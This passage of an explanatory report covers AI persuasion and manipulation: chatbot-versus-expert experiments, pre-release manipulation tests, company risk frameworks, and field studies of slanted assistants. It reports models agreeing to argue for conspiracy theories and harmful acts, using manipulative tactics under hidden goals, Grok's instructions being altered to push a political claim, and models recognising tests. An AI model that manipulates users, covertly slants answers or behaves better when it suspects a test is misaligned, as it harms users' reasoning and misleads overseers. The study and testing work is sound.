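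In the benchmark, Chen and colleagues reused the factual instruction from the UK experiments and found no overall benefit. The instruction made three models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. Developers and regulators therefore cannot assume that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive will do the same for another.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

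*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes the most demanding comparison with people, covering four experiments, 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The AI models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to provide information.

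The human persuaders had strong incentives. Most competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to AI. To find the tournament winners, the researchers put 1,154 people through four elimination rounds and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose which policies everyone would argue about.

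| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift against control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

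The first four leads are based on AI's average across three experiments, and the last compares the coached debaters with AI in their own experiment. In the same comparison, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching.

No individual persuader in the first two experiments did as well as AI did on average. The highest of the 318 individual estimates, which count coached debaters both before and after coaching, was 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with people, depending on the group. Clark (2026) called the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research.

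### When the experts drew level

The researchers also tried to find conditions under which people could match AI. They invited the debaters back and gave them a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind. The debaters could also practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their transcripts. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, too little to rule out chance.

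Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made some of the AI models wait about as long as a debater and keep their replies to a similar length. The difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

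This result suggests that AI outperformed champion debaters because it could say more in the time available, not because it argued better with the same number of words. The finding does little to reduce concern about misuse, since a propagandist would have no reason to slow the chatbot down. But the experiment may exaggerate the difference in speed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared arguments.

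The number of factual claims again predicted persuasiveness well. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims reduced the figure to 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false, since whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

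The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, however. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose their claims better or developed them more fully.

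### The donation trial

Participants lose nothing by changing a number on a survey, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give away money. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a typed conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

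The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

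The trial is strong evidence that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they believe, but weaker evidence that AI would replace the canvassers in their usual work. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Asking a stranger for £36 of their own money is different from asking someone to give up part of a bonus they received minutes earlier. Canvassers also normally rely on their voice, face and manner, which they could not use in the trial.

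### The sceptical reading

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beat the experts in those settings but doubts that it is as persuasive as they are in general. The article, which the research organisation Forethought published in October 2026, defines persuasion broadly to include winning attention, building relationships, shaping what people want, deceiving them and inventing new ideologies, as well as arguing with one person. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the median human and the median professional, such as a salesperson, writer, marketer or diplomat, at these skills as a whole.

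Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of the world than to the experiments, reasoning that if AI were at or above the professional level, its influence should be more visible by now. This argument depends on the broad definition of persuasive skill, which includes mass persuasion and under which AI rates lower for failing to reach a mass audience. If strength and reach are separate premises, the lack of visible influence may show only that few people have long political conversations with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them.

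The experiments do have several features that could inflate AI's effect or its lead:

- **Paid participants.** The researchers paid people to pay attention, and those who volunteer for studies may be unusually willing to listen. This probably inflates the size of every effect. It is less of a problem for the comparison between AI and humans, because both talked to the same kind of participant.
- **Text only.** Typing favours a system that can write 294 words in an instant. People may do better by voice or in person, although *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites studies that found little benefit from video. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the results do not show that AI could out-persuade a friend or a family doctor.
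- **Small sums.** Linch thinks the donation trial overstates its results, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict larger gifts.
- **Unfamiliar issues.** People who knew less about a policy were easier for AI to persuade. Its lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 points among those with relatively more. Unfamiliarity therefore explains part of the lead but not most of it.

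Other evidence suggests that experiments could understate what AI can do. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o on arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of its arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the model to run accounts on the forum, those accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. A malicious user would be willing to tell such lies, which most researchers would not allow in an experiment. But the two percentiles measure different things, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much the lies helped.

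AI is more persuasive than experts in a typed conversation with a stranger who has agreed to take part, and both readings are compatible with that result. The evidence does not yet show whether AI is also better than experts at building trust over months, speaking to a crowd or negotiating a treaty. Outside campaigns and tilted assistants rely mostly on text, so the result already supports the level of persuasiveness those threat models require. A persuasion race would require AI to keep people committed to an ideology for years, which no experiment has come close to testing.

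### Is there a ceiling?

Even a perfect persuader could not move someone who already agrees, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI's lead over humans was smaller among people whose initial views were closer to the proposal. A psychological limit on how far a conversation can shift people who disagree would matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that imply such a limit, because people are wary of attempts to influence them, but also expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future.

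If AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides, the amount people can take in should limit that advantage. At full speed, AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words). An adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need about eight minutes to read them, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. If the AI doubled its output, most participants would not have time to read it all.

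Additional claims also appear to have less effect as they accumulate. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, the 25 extra claims that AI made at full speed should have added 7.5 points over the slowed version, but they added 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

The evidence on whether newer models persuade better is mixed. The best unmodified model in the 2025 UK experiments moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the models in the 2026 experiments averaged about 13. That is a small increase for a period in which AI improved greatly at mathematics and programming. However, the two sets of experiments used different issues. On the immigration question in the United States, the effect rose more, from about 13 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 with later models.

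The apparent ceiling applies to single, information-heavy conversations, and none of these results rules out a method that persuades in some other way. The reward model in the 2025 experiments evaluated only the next reply. A developer could instead train a system on what people believe after weeks of conversation, which might teach it to build trust first and argue later.

### What "superhuman persuasion" would have to mean

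People use "superhuman persuasion" to mean very different abilities. One is beating every human persuader who took part in a large experiment, which AI has already done in typed conversations about UK policy. Another is being able to convince anyone of anything. The evidence shows nothing close to this, since about half of the people who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking with AI.

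Linch defines "genuinely superhuman persuasion" as being meaningfully better than the best humans in each field in several important respects. Examples of such people include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. This standard is closer to what many people fear than beating a sample of debaters, but it is hard to test. Researchers can't randomly assign diplomatic crises to an AI or a leading diplomat, and a famous politician's success depends partly on fame and office.

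A testable claim that AI persuades better than people has to specify the task, the medium, the audience, the time allowed and the human opponents. It also has to specify whether the persuaders may lie, whether the AI may work at full speed, and what counts as success, such as a change of opinion, a vote or a sum of money. For example, someone could claim that an AI will raise more money by telephone than any of a charity's ten best fundraisers when members of the public are randomly assigned to callers and give their own money. The claim would be false if even one fundraiser did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

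A test of whether AI persuades better than people should count everyone the persuaders tried to contact, including those who hung up at once. Existing experiments mostly measure what happens after a conversation has begun, so they cannot show whether AI is also better at getting people to listen. A fundraiser who persuades listeners half as often as another but keeps three times as many on the line would get more donations.

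## Testing models for manipulation before release

The second premise, direction, requires AI systems to push people mostly the same way. The push could come from an instruction, as when a front group tells a chatbot to argue for a no vote, or from a leaning the model picked up in training. Developers look for both before they release a model. They mostly measure propensity, which is how often a model attempts persuasion or uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. They less often measure efficacy, which is how much the model's messages change beliefs or behavior, because measuring it requires human participants.

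### Question sets and simulated audiences

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of prompts. Testers send each prompt to the model and grade the reply, often with a second AI model as the judge. DarkBench, one of several sets that Akbulut and colleagues review, checks for flattery and for tricks that keep users talking, among other things. Developers can rerun the same prompts on every new version, so the method is good at catching changes. It could also provide evidence that a model leans one way on an issue, which a single conversation can't. For example, a tester might ask an assistant about Question 4 in 500 different wordings and find that 450 of the answers favour yes.

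A test that uses fixed prompts has no listener whose mind could change, so it can't measure whether the model persuades anyone. A test that grades only one reply also misses a model that spends three friendly turns building trust before it applies pressure.

A second AI model can play the person being persuaded. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4.5 tried to persuade an older model, GPT-4o, to donate part of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 collected donations more often than OpenAI's other models, partly by asking for only two or three dollars.

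The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk from leading models. For a 2026 report with the same title, the laboratory had models try to shift the opinions of other models. Countermeasures cut the opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36% without reducing the models' general capabilities.

A smaller shift in a simulated participant's beliefs doesn't establish that a person's would also shift less. A language model has no money to lose and no party loyalty, and its training may have made it agreeable. Akbulut and colleagues ran one of their tests with both real and simulated participants, and found manipulative tactics in more than twice as many replies when the participants were simulated. They think this is probably because the two groups behave differently in conversation. Simulations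 also allow researchers to give a model more aggressive instructions than would be ethical with people.

### Willingness to persuade

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses before others do. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a test of this kind called the Attempt to Persuade Eval and published the first results in August 2025. Leading models refused nearly every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit it, which exposed a gap in their safety training.

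In the test, researchers instruct a model to convince a user of a statement and tell it the user's own view. They record whether the reply attempts to persuade. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" through political controversies and conspiracy theories to recruitment for terrorism. The original test covered 12 models from five providers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models.

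| Model | Tested | Attempts on conspiracy theories | Attempts on plainly harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2025 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | Nearly all | 60–90%, depending on the topic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | Nearly all | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 80–85% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 80–85% | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | Nearly all | About 90% |

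The plainly harmful acts include mass murder, torture and human trafficking. In 2025 even the most cautious model tried to persuade users in favor of such acts about a quarter of the time, so the later GPT and Claude models are a clear improvement. Their results also show that developers can get a leading model to refuse nearly all such requests. Gemini 3 Pro did not refuse at that rate.

Gemini's results varied so much with the model and settings that a regulator would learn very little from a single percentage for "Gemini". Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when it reasoned briefly before answering, but on only about 25% when it reasoned at length. The rate was 75% with a milder instruction that left out the mention of a research study and the order to persuade as if the model's life depended on it. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro,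 whereas the Flash models had done worse in the previous generation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every level of reasoning.

A model that almost never argues for murder or torture can still be used for mass political persuasion, because swinging a referendum does not require promoting violence. The two most cautious models still argued for conspiracy theories at least four times out of five, and the models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark almost never refused to argue about immigration or the minimum wage. Developers could train models to refuse these subjects too, but then debate coaches, novelists and honest campaigners could not use them for such arguments either.

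The test counts only attempts to persuade, because researchers cannot ethically measure success by trying to talk real people into terrorism. Retraining a model can also remove its refusals. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, GPT-4o refused 10–40% of the time on harmful topics, but a version retrained slightly to remove its safeguards almost never refused.

### Google DeepMind's trial with people

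Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments to test whether manipulation by a model works, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on personal finance and one on health.

In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements, so participants had no prior opinions of them.

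Participants then learned more about their topic in one of three randomly assigned ways:

- explicit steering: they talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as moving them towards the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics
- non-explicit steering: they talked with a model that had a hidden goal and no instructions about tactics, except that it must not deceive them or invent information
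- control: they read cards whose arguments favoured one side, without any AI

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, after which participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions. The first was whether to make a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second involved money. Policy participants could give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. American and British finance participants could keep an extra $1 or £1 or stake it on the mix of funds they had chosen, believing that it might double or halve. Health participants could trade part of their bonus for a few days' supply of their chosen supplement. The campaign groups and investment returns were also fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided.

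The analysis counted people who were neutral or already leaned toward the model's position as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted people who leaned the other way as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from the trial's raw counts.

| Domain | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
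|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
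| Health | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Bought a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where nearly twice as many people switched funds after talking with it as after reading the cards. More people also staked their own money after talking with the model, but they staked it on whatever mix they had chosen, so the stake measures willingness to act after a conversation more than obedience to the model. In policy, the model changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but chance could explain the small rise in donations. In health, neither kind of behaviour changed detectably, and the model with no manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

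People's views on health may still be vulnerable to AI. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, so the model had a stronger baseline to beat. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable about health, giving it 2.8 out of 5 under non-explicit steering, compared with 4.3 in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about medical subjects may have made it repetitive. A model without that caution might be more persuasive.

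Results also differed by country, with participants in India differing from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to make commitments, including financial ones, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested a model only on Americans and released it worldwide would know little about its effects on people in India.

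*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the trial, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The trial could overstate the risk of manipulation because participants could not leave the browser window to check what the model told them. It could also understate the risk because they had little at stake, had no relationship with the chatbot, and encountered it only in text. The company plans to study audio, video and conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

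### Why manipulative tactics did not predict success

For the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues also had an AI judge mark every reply that contained one of eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

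The 8.8% figure is evidence that a model with a persuasive goal will sometimes manipulate people without being told to. It does not measure the model's own leaning, because the researchers gave it the goal. A set of simulated conversations comes closer to measuring that. When Gemini 3 Pro only had to help a simulated person reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering in the same simulations. These figures do not show whether the model favoured one side of a question, since a reply can be slanted without containing any of the eight cues.

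Explicit steering produced more than three times as many replies with cues as non-explicit steering. In the policy experiments, 49% of opponents flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that chance could explain. If the cues accounted for most of the persuasion, the difference should have been much larger. Explicit steering did have a detectable advantage in strengthening beliefs about finance and flipping beliefs about health, but the researchers did not count cues in those experiments.

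People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. A simpler explanation for the weak link is that ordinary arguments caused most of the belief change. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations with more factual claims persuaded more people.

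The counts are also uncertain. On clear examples, the AI judge agreed with outside experts 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. People had trouble with these replies too, and experts and laypeople agreed no more often than they would by chance.

A developer who read only the transcripts could overestimate how much an update had reduced a model's influence. If the update cut the share of replies with manipulative cues from 30% to 9%, the model would look much safer, yet it might change about as many minds as before. Cutting the cues would still be worthwhile, because manipulation damages a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. But transcripts cannot replace measurements of influence, because a model could move opinion a long way with accurate, one-sided facts and still pass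 a transcript test.

### How much is too much?

Companies that test for dangerous abilities usually decide in advance which results would require extra safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI did this for persuasion in December 2023, when it included it as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It defined "medium" persuasiveness as comparable to a typical news article and "high" as comparable to something that changes a whole country, such as the slogan of a winning political campaign. A model at the "critical" level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release any model that remained above medium after safeguards, and it rated both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as medium.

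The high level was hard to test for. A slogan changes a country partly because millions of people hear it, so no experiment on individuals can establish that a chatbot has matched its effect.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

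Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The most recent version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* is 3.1, from 17 April 2026.

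Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its own interactions with people. The threshold also requires uplift, meaning that the model's influence must result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is a better fit for a chatbot that argues with voters than for a swarm whose posts people read without knowingly talking to a machine.

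Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to warn that a model may be approaching it. If a model reached the critical level, the company would have to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Google labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and does not state in the framework how large a change in belief would count as substantial. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a published experiment whether a model has reached the critical level.

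Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model used manipulative tactics more than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of a flipped belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test was too small to tell whether the increase was real. They think Gemini 3 Pro had most likely become more persuasive. Google's error bars are also wide enough to be consistent with no change, so the result supports neither concern nor reassurance. The later trial with 10,101 people does not resolve the dispute, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards and not with an older model.

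Google published a much longer assessment for its next generation, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation and includes testing by outside organisations. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the summary, in which Google could not rule out that the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, providing dangerous biological information, and evading human oversight. The list omits manipulation, which suggests that Google considered Argon further from the manipulation threshold than from the other three. The chapter on safeguards against misuse accordingly covers cyberattacks and weapons but has no section on manipulation.

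xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also assesses manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) places it beside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction among the abilities that people could use for good or ill.

European rules reduce the effect of these differences. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. Signatories must write scenarios, in effect threat models, that explain how each risk could come about. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even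 though it dropped that risk from its own framework.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

OpenAI and Google disagree less about the facts than about what a framework for catastrophes should cover. Both expect persuasion to do its damage slowly and rely on society to respond, which is why Google advises against costly security measures for highly manipulative models. A stolen model that helped someone release a pathogen could kill people before anyone understood what had happened, whereas journalists and rival campaigners would have weeks to answer a persuasive chatbot.

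This is a good argument about a single campaign in a country with a working press. It is weaker against threat models in which society loses collective control over belief, because in those models persuasion damages the institutions that are supposed to respond. Measuring severity in deaths and dollars also assumes the conclusion, since a country could lose the ability to correct its mistakes and suffer no deaths for years.

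Kowal and colleagues argue that even a small success rate could cause serious harm on subjects such as terrorism. If extremists got a model to hold 10 million conversations and it recruited one person in a million, they would gain ten recruits. This reasoning supports refusing extreme requests, which has few downsides. Delaying a model's release because it is good at political argument would have much larger downsides and would need stronger evidence.

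Sceptics can also point out that persuasiveness is hard to separate from usefulness. The instruction that worked best in the UK experiments was to provide facts and evidence, so making a model less persuasive might also make it less informative. A limit on legitimate persuasion would affect a doctor's chatbot that explained vaccines as well as a propagandist's. Google's definition deals with part of this problem by requiring severe harm, but the same model can run both chatbots, and testers cannot know before release which one customers will build.

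OpenAI can still run tests after dropping the category, but its decision removed the commitment to hold back a model that proved too persuasive. How much that commitment mattered depends on whether anyone could have measured the "high" level reliably enough to enforce it, and no company has yet published a test that measures it that reliably.

### A chatbot that changed after release

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's pay. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions early that morning without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. Its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly made similar claims about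 South Africa.

It was the second such change in three months. In February, Grok's instructions had briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

Both incidents show that a few lines of text can slant a widely used chatbot's answers within hours, with no retraining and no persuasive skill beyond what the model already has. This is the tilted assistant threat model in its crudest form. Neither incident shows how many readers, if any, changed their minds. The May change was easy to detect because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about sport. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to notice it.

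Testing before release could not have caught either change, because both were made later. Even without interference, the released system may differ from the one tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, describes tests on a nearly final version. Company frameworks also focus mainly on outside attackers. Google considers misuse by its own staff and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those measures could stop a rogue employee but not an owner who ordered the change.

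Tests of the usual size would also miss a slight tilt. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant had raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%. Google DeepMind's policy experiments had about 1,200 per group. Yet in the referendum calculation, a hidden slant with an effect of one percentage point was more dangerous than open conversations.

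Models may also recognise that they are being tested. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on whether this affected its results. A model that behaved better when it suspected a test would appear less manipulative in testing than it is with ordinary users.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions, require a review of every change and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Published instructions help outsiders only if they match the ones in use, and they do not reveal a slant that comes from training. Outside researchers could run a more independent check by asking each popular assistant the same few hundred political questions every day and comparing its answers with the previous day's and with its rivals'.

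## Whether persuasive AI reaches people outside experiments

Most experiments so far cannot test whether AI persuasion reaches people, because the researchers make sure participants see the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most studies of AI persuasion rely on this "enforced exposure" and ignore whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate. Their experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom found penalties for outreach that tries to persuade and for outreach that uses AI. Outside an experiment, someone who disapproves of a campaign's chatbot can delete its message.

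### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Kalla's field experiment, which supplied the persuasion rates for the referendum calculation, comes closer to ordinary use. Kalla registered the design in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

- hidden persuasion: a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
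- no persuasion: an unmodified chatbot
- open persuasion: an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

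The small figure is an average over everyone in the hidden-persuasion arm, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. It therefore combines how often people gave the chatbot an opening with how far it moved them when they did. The same average is compatible with very different effects on the people who raised the topic, if it had no effect on the rest:

| Share of users who raised the topic (invented) | Average shift among them (standard deviations) |
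|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the top row, hidden arguments barely work even on people who hear them. In the bottom row, they work almost as well as an open conversation, and the experiment found little effect because few people discussed the policy. Either case would be reassuring about that policy over those eight weeks. But if the bottom row is correct, the experiment's small effect would be a poor guide to subjects people ask about often, such as an approaching election or a war.

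The estimate is also imprecise. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes might reduce this to about ±0.05, in which case the true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. That whole range is far below 0.36, so the contrast between hidden and open persuasion holds. But an experiment with 3,160 people cannot distinguish the break-even figure of 0.26% from zero, so the ranking of threats in the referendum example is uncertain.

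Kalla tested one economic policy, and the chatbot always took the side the user opposed. A chatbot's owner who wanted to swing a vote might have more success targeting undecided people. The open conversation also came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade before Kalla measured it.

Kalla's conclusion is strongest for a campaign that has to coax strangers into a conversation, and weaker for an assistant whose users choose to ask it for political advice.

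### Slanted autocomplete

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., *Science Advances*, March 2026) found a much larger effect from hidden influence. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about a public issue, some with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, much as email programs do. The researchers had slanted the suggestions. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts.

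In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most people judged the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the bias. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments presented as ordinary text. Neither warning people about the bias nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this surprised the team, because both measures had protected people in earlier research on misinformation.

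One explanation is that users effectively write the slanted opinion themselves. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* notes that psychologists already knew writing in favour of a view can change a person's attitude. But participants' attitudes shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A rejected suggestion could still bring an argument to mind while someone is deciding what to say.

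Half a point is an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5. If opinions on that scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, which would not be unusual for a divisive issue, the shift would be about 0.4 standard deviations. That is more than ten times Kalla's estimate for hidden persuasion and close to the estimate for an open conversation.

Both results can be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had everyone write about the issue, so everyone in the AI group encountered the slant while thinking about the subject. In Kalla's experiment, the chatbot could argue its position only when a conversation offered an opportunity, which may never have happened for some users. The autocomplete survey came right after the task, whereas Kalla's participants could have forgotten an argument from the second week by the eighth. The autocomplete also pushed everyone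 the same way on a given issue, while Kalla's chatbot had to argue against what each person already believed.

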